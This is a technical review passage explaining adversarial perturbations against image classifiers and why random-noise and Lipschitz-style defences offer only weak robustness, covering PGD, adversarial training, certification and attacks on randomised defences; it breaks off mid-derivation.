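# Why random noise and Lipschitz constraints defend deep image classifiers only weakly against adversarial perturbations

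## Adversarial perturbations and how robustness is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In image recognition the change is often too faint for a person to see, yet a network that labelled the original photograph correctly labels the altered one an ostrich. Researchers have known since 2013 that deep neural networks have this weakness, and they have published hundreds of hardened models since. Two families of defence start from the intuition that a classifier's output should change slowly as the image changes. One adds random noise to the input, and the other imposes a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much each layer of the network can magnify a change. Both give some protection, though less than this intuition would lead one to expect. Measuring the shortfall requires some care over units and over what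 counts as evidence of robustness.

### From pixels to scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers whose length is the dimension d, with one number from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness) for each colour channel of each pixel. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. ImageNet is a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, and at the usual 224 by 224 pixels d = 150,528. Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write perturbation sizes as fractions like 8/255, meaning eight steps of brightness.

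A deep network passes this list through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores low relative to the others. The usual measure of a trained network is clean accuracy, the percentage of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly.

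The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. Its size means little by itself, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the margin by ten without changing any prediction or the perturbations that would overturn it. The margin is informative only when compared with how fast the scores change as the image changes.

### Following the gradient

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss, and how quickly the loss would rise. The attack uses the same calculation as training, but changes the image instead of the weights.

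*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; online copy dated 2017) used gradient descent this way against support vector machines and small neural networks. The attacker lowers the classifier's score for the true class while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original. In one example, the classifier labelled an altered handwritten 3 as a 7. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF file got it past a linear classifier almost every time. An attacker who did not know the detector, and had to train a substitute on 100 samples, did only slightly worse.

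Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. They searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the network give x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they used an approximate optimiser, which succeeded on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two brightness steps out of 255. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or networks trained on different data, so an attacker does not necessarily need the target's weights.

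A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here δ is the perturbation, L is the loss for image x with correct label y, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Every value moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. On an ImageNet photograph, a step the size of the smallest change an 8-bit image can record changed the label given by GoogLeNet, another leading network of the time.

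Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score, w·x, to explain why such small perturbations suffice. If the n weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though the cap on each pixel stays fixed. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m, the same as changing 96 pixel values of average weight by their full range, each in the harmful direction. On ImageNet, with half that ε and the same m, it is about 2,360m, though real networks with more inputs may well have smaller weights. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train, and that this makes them linear enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

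The standard attack today takes many small steps in place of one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted image whenever a step overshoots the limit.

### How large a small change is

Any claim about robustness needs a limit on the size of the perturbation, which is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the ℓ∞ norm by arguing that a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel change is too small for the camera or file format to record. It is doubtful whether either norm tracks what people see, a question that *Adversarial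 robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines for networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

The same number means very different things in the two norms. A change of ℓ2 size r, spread evenly, alters each pixel value by r/√d. Going the other way, a change that moves every value by ε has ℓ2 size ε√d. The square root of d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, which gives these conversions:

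| Limit on the attacker | Benchmark | In the other unit |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 size 36/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.65/255 on every pixel value |
| ℓ2 size 36/255 | ImageNet | 0.09/255 on every pixel value |
| ℓ2 size 1 | ImageNet | 0.66/255 on every pixel value |
| ℓ∞ size 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 size up to 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ size 4/255 | ImageNet | ℓ2 size up to 6.1 |

Papers on Lipschitz-constrained networks commonly use an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which permits a change of 36 brightness steps to a single value, or less than one step to each value if the change is spread evenly over the whole image. So a proof that covers every ℓ2 change up to 36/255 on CIFAR-10 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.65/255. To cover the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 this way, the ℓ2 proof would have to extend to a radius of 1.74, about twelve times as large.

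### Adversarial training

The main practical defence is adversarial training: attack the network while it learns, and train it on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. They first fix a perturbation set S, the changes against which the network must keep its answer, and then look for weights θ that solve

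min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, in practice a few steps of PGD on each batch of images (seven in their CIFAR-10 experiments). The outer minimum is the training, an ordinary weight update on the perturbed batch. The strength of the inner attack matters a great deal. Networks they trained against the one-step method with large ε learned to handle that method's narrow range of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. Network size matters too, since small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

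### What surviving an attack proves

Empirical robustness is a classifier's accuracy on test images perturbed by a known attack, and it can vary considerably with the attack used. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With ℓ∞ perturbations limited to 8/255, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think PGD was close to the best possible gradient-based attack, because it reached almost the same loss from 100,000 random starting points around a test image. But similar losses do not rule out a worse perturbation that PGD did not find.

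PGD can also fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one failure to the loss that PGD usually maximizes. When a network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, that loss goes flat, and numerical rounding turns its gradient into exact zeros. In one published CIFAR-10 model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD could not find a useful direction. Croce and Hein divided the model's scores by a constant, which does not change its predictions, and the measured robustness dropped. Biggio and colleagues had a similar problem in 2013. Their neural networks seemed much safer than their support vector machines, largely because the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled.

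Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, the third is another gradient-based method, and the fourth only queries the model's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then used AutoAttack as the basis for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that has become the usual reference for empirical robustness.

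Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the adversarially trained models on that leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust entry in each category stood as follows:

| Benchmark and limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

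The newest models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, so better results may now exist. These results are still far above the 45.8% of 2017, even though AutoAttack is a harsher test than twenty steps of PGD. The last column somewhat overstates the loss of clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have different architectures or extra training data. When Bunzel matched architectures on ImageNet, the average loss was 8.5 points. Progress under these limits may also have a ceiling. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which CIFAR-10 robustness rose with network and data size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

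### What a certificate adds

Certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof. A certificate, or certified radius, is a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction, including perturbations that nobody has thought of. Certified accuracy at size ε is the share of test images that the model both classifies correctly and certifies out to at least ε. For a given model, norm and ε, and the same test images, the three quantities line up:

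certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical accuracy

True robust accuracy generally can't be computed for large networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, that exact verification of a standard network is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the network's size. Accuracy under attack overestimates true robust accuracy when the attack misses adversarial examples that exist. Certified accuracy underestimates it when the proof is loose, so a network with a certified accuracy of zero may still be very hard to fool.

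Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, which a linear classifier illustrates. If it decides between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, the ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. Certifying the classifier therefore takes one division, but if the distance is tiny, the classifier is fragile even though the certificate is valid. Adversarial training tends to produce the opposite, a network that withstands every attack tried on it but has no proof of robustness. A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable. If the network confidently mistakes a cat for a truck, the certificate guarantees that it will classify nearby pictures of the cat as trucks too. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the network classifies correctly.

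Szegedy and colleagues recognized in 2013 that limiting how much a perturbation can change a network's output could lead to a proof of robustness. If no allowed perturbation can move any class score by more than s, the prediction cannot change when the margin between the top two scores exceeds 2s, because the winning score can fall by at most s and the runner-up can rise by at most s. A Lipschitz constraint keeps s small by restricting every layer. The certified perturbation size is then the margin divided by a multiple of the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Random noise can also limit how quickly the scores change. Averaging the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image gives a result that changes only gradually with the image, because the distributions of noisy copies around two nearby images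 largely overlap.

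## Why random noise rarely hits an adversarial direction

An image classifier will often label a photograph correctly despite visible random noise, yet fail on an adversarial perturbation too faint to see. Whether a perturbation causes an error depends on its direction as well as its size. An image has thousands of pixel values, and in a space with that many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the one an attacker would choose. Even a huge number of random perturbations may therefore not include one that causes an error.

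### A linear classifier

A perturbation δ changes a linear classifier's score w·x + b by w·δ. Of all perturbations with ℓ2 norm r, the most harmful points along the weight vector w or directly against it, depending on the class, and moves the score by r‖w‖₂.

Now replace it with a random perturbation r·u, where u has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction. Since no direction is special, one can rotate the axes until w lies along the first of them, and the change in the score becomes r‖w‖u₁. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so that average must be 1/d. The first coordinate then has a typical size of 1/√d, and the random perturbation moves the score by about

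r‖w‖ / √d

The aligned perturbation is more effective by a factor of √d, or about 388 on ImageNet.

Drawing more random samples hardly helps, because the tails of this distribution are thin. On CIFAR-10, the chance that a random direction has at least a tenth of the full effect is roughly one in 70 million. On ImageNet, a tenth of the full effect lies 39 standard deviations from the mean, so in practice a random direction never reaches it.

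Most work on noise uses Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The ℓ2 size of this noise is very close to σ√d, but its component along w has a standard deviation of only σ, regardless of the dimension d. With σ = 0.1 on ImageNet, the noise has a size of about 39 but typically moves the score no further than a perturbation of size 0.1 along w.

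### Giving the attacker a little control

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied cases between random noise and a full attack, which they call semi-random noise. They picked m directions at random and let the attacker use the worst perturbation that combines them. With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d, the input dimension, it is a full attack.

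For a linear classifier with weight vector w and d-dimensional inputs, the projection of w onto a random m-dimensional subspace has length about ‖w‖√(m/d). The nearest error inside the subspace is therefore about √(d/m) times as far away as the nearest error overall. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this holds with high probability, with constants close to 1 once m reaches a few hundred. The constants are much looser for m = 1, because a single random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary.

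Because the required perturbation grows only with the square root of d/m, an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions (m = 0.01d) needs one just 10 times as large as an unrestricted attacker. On ImageNet, if the unrestricted attack needs an ℓ2 size of 0.2, the restricted one needs about 2. Spread evenly over the image, that is a change of 1.3 brightness steps out of 255, which most people would probably not notice.

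Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so the result needs an extra condition. Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its most sharply bent point, on whichever side has less room. If the ball has radius R, the curvature κ is 1/R. For the boundary with each nearby class, at distance r from the image, they required

κ · r ≤ 0.2 · m/d

with a further constant that makes the condition stricter when m is small. The factor m/d appears because a restricted attacker has to travel √(d/m) times as far, and a curved boundary bends away from a flat one by an amount that grows with the square of the distance travelled. For m = 0.01d, the radius of curvature has to be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. For pure random noise on ImageNet, it has to be at least 750,000 times that distance.

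They then measured the ratio on two small networks trained on MNIST (a benchmark of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and on two larger ones, VGG-F and VGG-19, trained on ImageNet. For each network they took 1,000 images, drew a new random subspace for each image, and divided the measured ratio by √(d/m), so a perfect match with the theory would give 1. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 for m between d/4 and d/100, although results for individual images varied considerably on the smaller networks.

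This is good evidence about an attacker with slight control, but weaker evidence about pure noise. Fawzi and colleagues showed pure noise on only one image, a cauliflower that VGG-F labelled an artichoke once the noise was large enough to see. They also inspected the curvature of the decision boundaries by eye in two-dimensional slices, because curvature is hard to estimate numerically in so many dimensions. The boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met. In some slices, the curvature was low enough to satisfy the condition for m = 0.001d, which is still about 150 dimensions on ImageNet.

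The subspace doesn't have to be random. Another demonstration used only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled across the picture. An invisible pattern of these words made the classifier label the picture "pineapple".

### What training on noisy images penalises

*Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed training the network on noisy images as a defence, so that it learns to keep its answer when the input changes. Gaussian noise was meant to cover many directions at once and smooth the network's confidence. It adds almost no computation, since drawing random numbers takes far less than running an attack on every training image.

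Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, had already worked out what such training does when the noise is small. Take a network with one output y(x) and a target t, and let the loss be ½(y − t)². Add noise ξ with mean zero and variance σ² per pixel value, and expand the output to second order:

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξ·g + ½ ξᵀHξ

Here g is the gradient of the output with respect to the image, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Put this into the loss and average over the noise. The terms linear in ξ cancel, and the average of (ξ·g)² is σ²‖g‖². There is also a term that multiplies the prediction error y − t by the second derivatives. Bishop showed that it vanishes to this order at the minimum, where the output equals the average target. What remains is

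average noisy loss ≈ clean loss + (σ²/2) ‖g‖²

So noise does penalise the length of the gradient, which determines how fast an aligned perturbation changes the output, but the penalty has very little weight. Noise of total size r has σ² = r²/d, which makes the penalty r²‖g‖²/2d. If the same noise pointed entirely along the gradient, the penalty would be r²‖g‖²/2, which is d times larger. This factor is the square of the √d gap. To penalise the gradient as heavily as an aligned perturbation of size 0.5, the noise needs σ = 0.5 on every pixel value, which is half the full brightness range.

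Classifiers usually train with a cross-entropy loss, which compares predicted probabilities with the correct labels. With this loss, when the logistic function turns a score into a probability p, Bishop's result amounts to a penalty of (σ²/2) · p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the score. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the penalty nearly disappears once the network is confident about a training image, even if the score changes steeply.

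The expansion holds only for small noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that penalising the gradient directly had a limited effect at practical settings and could not explain the gains from noise training. At these noise levels, it is more useful to consider where the noisy copies lie, which is nearly always close to a sphere of radius σ√d around the image. Training on them lowers the average loss on that sphere but does not guarantee low loss inside it, where the attacker's small perturbations lie.

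Kireev and colleagues observed this when they trained a CIFAR-10 network only on images with noise of σ = 0.05, which lies near a sphere of radius 2.77, and measured its average loss at other noise levels. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and higher on both sides, so the network did worse on cleaner images than on the noise it had trained with. Clean accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. Adding noise to only half of the images removed most of the problem on CIFAR-10. This worked less well on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where the loss at σ = 0.2 was still about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45.

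Adversarial training with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 did not have this problem. It also raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with blur, fog, noise and other common corruptions from 74.6% to 83.4%, even though these corruptions are about ten times larger than the training radius. Resistance to small worst-case changes carried over to much larger random ones, while resistance to random changes gives much less protection against worst-case ones.

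### Attacks on noise-trained networks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the 2017 defence and attacked it with an optimiser that searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation leading to a chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded on every image, with or without noise training. On MNIST, training with σ = 0.3 raised the average size of the perturbation needed from 2.04 to 2.66. On CIFAR-10, training with σ = 0.05 raised it from 0.56 to 0.66. The training noise had a size of about 8.4 on MNIST and 2.77 on CIFAR-10, so these networks were trained on random changes three to four times larger than the adversarial perturbations that fooled them.

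In both cases the gain is about twice σ. One would expect a gain of that order of magnitude if noise training mainly makes a network robust to steps of a few σ in the worst direction, but two measurements can't establish this. Carlini and Wagner added that adversarial training increases the required perturbation by considerably more.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, similarly found that noise training moderately improved the robustness of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks to PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, where they could compare the two, adversarial training improved it more. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network whose layers discard part of the image's frequency content. It was robust to Gaussian noise but failed against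 gradient-based attacks.

Experiments in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) suggest why the gain from noise is small. Noise training alone mostly widened the margin and only slightly reduced how fast the margin changes with the image. Combining noise with label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability somewhat below 100% for the correct class, sharply reduced the gradient and greatly increased measured robustness. This may be because label smoothing keeps p away from 1, so the penalty on the gradient in Bishop's formula stays active. However, the measurements may overstate the robustness, because a very small gradient can also stall the attack, as Croce and Hein found with other defences.

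Another way to strengthen the penalty is to concentrate the noise in particular directions. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes networks trained with noise that is strongest in directions derived from attacks. Directions from three gradient-based attacks gave almost identical robustness. Directions derived from the network's response to plain Gaussian noise gave nearly as much, especially against attackers who know the weights. If this holds more widely, the important step may be to find the directions that the network amplifies, which might not require an attack.

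### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

Noise can still reveal something about adversarial perturbations, provided one looks at how often the network fails. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance D. A noisy copy crosses it when the noise component towards the boundary exceeds D. That component is normal with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

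D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For ImageNet with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The noise has a size of about 39, nearly 170 times that distance. A network can thus label 99 out of 100 very noisy copies correctly even when the clean image is only 0.15 brightness steps per pixel value from an error.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies and compared this σ with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. For most images, the results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted. The experiment also fills part of the gap left by Fawzi and colleagues, since it tests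 full Gaussian noise on many images.

However, PGD can miss nearer errors, and the formula describes only one boundary at a time. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies a miniature poodle. By the formula, the nearest such error is about 0.25 away. PGD found an error at 0.19, and an attack free to choose any wrong class found one at 0.024, where the network labelled the image an indri, a kind of lemur.

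Part of the link holds for any boundary shape. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier errs on a share μ of noisy copies (below one half), the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this maximum. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had earlier proved a bound of the same kind for a synthetic dataset. The theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies, so extending it to the clean image still requires a roughly flat boundary. It is also only an upper limit. Frequent errors in noise prove that adversarial perturbations of noisy images exist, but rare errors don't prove that they are far away. (Randomised smoothing obtains a lower limit, but for a different classifier, the majority vote over noisy copies.)

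The link between adversarial robustness and accuracy in noise has exceptions. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network withstands small ℓ∞ changes, apparently by rounding pixels towards black or white, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. The link has been more dependable on natural images, and Ford and colleagues used it as a quick check on defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences that only made gradients useless to the attacker, and none improved accuracy in noise.

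The relation between error rate and distance is extremely steep. With a flat boundary, the error rate in noise has to be this low for the nearest error to lie at a given distance:

| ℓ2 distance to the nearest error | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 in 10 million | 2.3% | 20% |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 in 100,000 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.04% |

At the same error rate, heavier noise implies a larger distance, but it also destroys information a network needs. Ford and colleagues' ImageNet network classified 75.9% of clean test images correctly, while one trained and tested with σ = 0.6 classified 59.7% of noisy ones correctly. Even at that noise level, a distance of 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. More training does not obviously help either. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, accuracy in noise was 99.4% on the training images but only 62.2% on the test images.

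These averages combine easy and hard images. The easy ones may have very low error rates, but on a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested with noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error for those images is at most 0.31 away, well inside the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

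## Noise added at prediction time and why attacks average it out

A network trained on noisy images is deterministic once training ends, so an attacker can follow its gradient. Other defences keep the randomness at prediction time, so the network processes the same image a little differently on every run. Even an attacker who knows all the weights can't know the next random draw, and the designers hoped that a perturbation tuned to one draw would fail on another. The only evidence for these defences is their measured accuracy under attack, whereas randomised smoothing, which also adds noise at prediction time, has a proven guarantee about the majority vote.

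### Resizing, noise layers and random transformations

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, added two random steps before existing ImageNet networks, which needed no retraining. The first step resizes the 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels. The second pads it with zeros to 331 by 331, with the image at a random position. Together they allow 12,528 possible patterns. Xie and colleagues reasoned that attacks with many steps overfit to the exact network under attack, so even a slight change of scale could destroy the perturbation.

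They tested the random steps on 5,000 images that their networks had classified correctly. Carlini and Wagner's optimiser reduced the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, to 0%, but adding the random steps raised accuracy on the same perturbed images to 96.9%. In a separate test, enlarging the perturbed images by a single pixel raised accuracy from 2.6% to 97.8%. This gain is less impressive than it looks because an attack that minimises the perturbation probably leaves its images only just past the decision boundary, where almost any change could bring them back.

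Xie and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and optimised against 21 fixed patterns at once. Accuracy fell to 62.9% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and to 32.8% under the fast gradient sign method with a limit of 10/255. They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second in a 2017 contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The combination scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone.

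Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, moved the noise inside the network. They added Gaussian noise before every convolution layer, with σ = 0.2 at the first and 0.1 at the rest, to disturb the attacker's gradient. To recover accuracy, they averaged the class probabilities over 50 runs. The network also has to be trained with the noise, because adding it only at prediction time cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 20% even without an attack.

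Their attacker used a version of Carlini and Wagner's method adapted to the randomness. At one strength setting, accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 8.9% for an undefended network and 47.9% for the 2017 noise-training defence that Carlini and Wagner later broke. At the strongest of the five tabulated settings, accuracy was 34.8%. Adversarial training in Mądry and colleagues' form did slightly better but took about ten times as long.

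Raff and colleagues went furthest in 2019 with Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies randomly chosen image transformations, including noise, blur, cropping, colour changes and JPEG compression, in random order and with random settings. According to Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT was 24 times as accurate under attack as adversarial training.

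### Following the gradient of the average

Let t be a random transformation and f(t(x)) the scores the network gives after applying it. A single run is unpredictable, but the average over all draws,

F(x) = E[ f(t(x)) ]

is a fixed function of the image. It has a gradient, which an attacker can estimate from m draws of their own:

∇F(x) ≈ (1/m) · [ ∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₘ(x)) ]

The attacker takes a PGD step along this average, makes new draws and repeats. This method, called expectation over transformation, requires knowing the distribution of the transformations but not which one the defender will draw next. The sampling error is proportional to 1/√m, so quadrupling the number of draws halves it.

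A linear score shows why secrecy about the draw is worth so little. With Gaussian noise ξ, the score of a perturbed image is

w·x + b + w·δ + w·ξ

In a linear model with score w·x, the perturbation δ adds the same w·δ on every draw, while the noise averages to zero. The noise is unlikely to cancel the perturbation on any one draw, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to w. With σ = 0.1, it fully cancels a perturbation of size 0.4 along w about once in 30,000 draws. The gradient is w regardless of the noise, so the attacker doesn't need to average over draws. In a deep network, the noise-averaged score F can differ from the original score f, because averaging smooths out features of f that are narrower than the noise. Any protection against an attacker who accounts for the noise has to come from that smoothing.

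Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. Attackers usually work around this by applying the real transformation when computing the scores and replacing it with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient. The approximation often treats the transformation as if it left the image unchanged.

### Accuracy under informed attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used these methods against defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Accuracy under attack with random resizing and padding fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even with a slightly smaller ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image on all ten runs. They found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its 21 patterns, and that the attack Xie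 and colleagues had thought impossible needed only a random sample of patterns at each step.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons in each layer. It was originally tested against a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, and their attack reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at the same perturbation limit.

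Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated such attacks with only one random draw per step and found that averaging over more draws at each step was mostly unnecessary. Given suitable step sizes and enough steps, plain iterative attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of images against five published defences. For random resizing and padding, 200 gradient computations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack. An iterative attack makes a new draw at every step, so it averages over draws anyway. Explicit averaging helped only with heavier randomness. On ImageNet with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the network gave a chosen wrong label for 40.3% of images after 100 steps with ten draws each, and for 34.8% after 1,000 steps with one draw each.

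BaRT took longer to break because its transformations are varied. Raff and colleagues had attacked it with small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and found that the networks imitated the transformations poorly. Each output pixel of a network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the one imitating cropping could not move image content far enough. An attack that ignored the transformations when computing the gradient did better, and one that used exact gradients wherever they existed did better still.

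They then built the strongest defence of this type they could, choosing from 33 transformations and tuning the settings automatically. Standard expectation over transformation reduced its accuracy only from 89.0% to 70.8%, which would have made the defence look very robust. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

The difference came from the spread of the gradient samples. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after T steps of a noisy gradient method shrinks like 1/T + s/√T, where s measures that spread, so a large s slows the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the spread by averaging the class scores before computing the loss. They also used the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score as the loss, gave more weight to gradients passing through the network's shortcut connections, and added momentum, which carries over information from earlier steps. Without momentum,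 accuracy fell only to 51%. The full attack still took over a thousand steps to level off.

| Defence | Benchmark | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| BaRT, rebuilt | Imagenette, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| Tuned random transformations | Imagenette, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| Tuned random transformations | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 33.8% | 29.9% |

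AutoAttack would have missed most of this weakness, since even with averaging added it left the tuned Imagenette defence at 85.5% accuracy. Its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which for a randomised network may just be an unlucky draw of the noise. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that randomness can leave some protection, though an adversarially trained network with similar clean accuracy reached 45.3% under attack.

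### What happens when the network learns the randomness

Heavy randomisation makes an ordinary network inaccurate, so defenders usually retrain it on randomised images. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection. A network is invariant to the randomisation if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every random draw t, where F now means the predicted class. The random step never changes such a network's prediction, even on an adversarial image.

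They worked this out exactly for a one-dimensional problem. Two equally common classes have values x centred at +1 and −1, each with standard deviation 1, and the best classifier takes the sign of x. An attacker can shift x by up to ε. Of the answers that were correct, the share that survives the attack is

Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1)

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The defence adds a random θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, so like many real transformations it both shifts and blurs the data. With s = √(1 + σ²), and the classifier left as it was, the surviving share becomes

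[ Φ(−ε/s) + Φ((2 − ε)/s) ] / [ Φ(0) + Φ(2/s) ]

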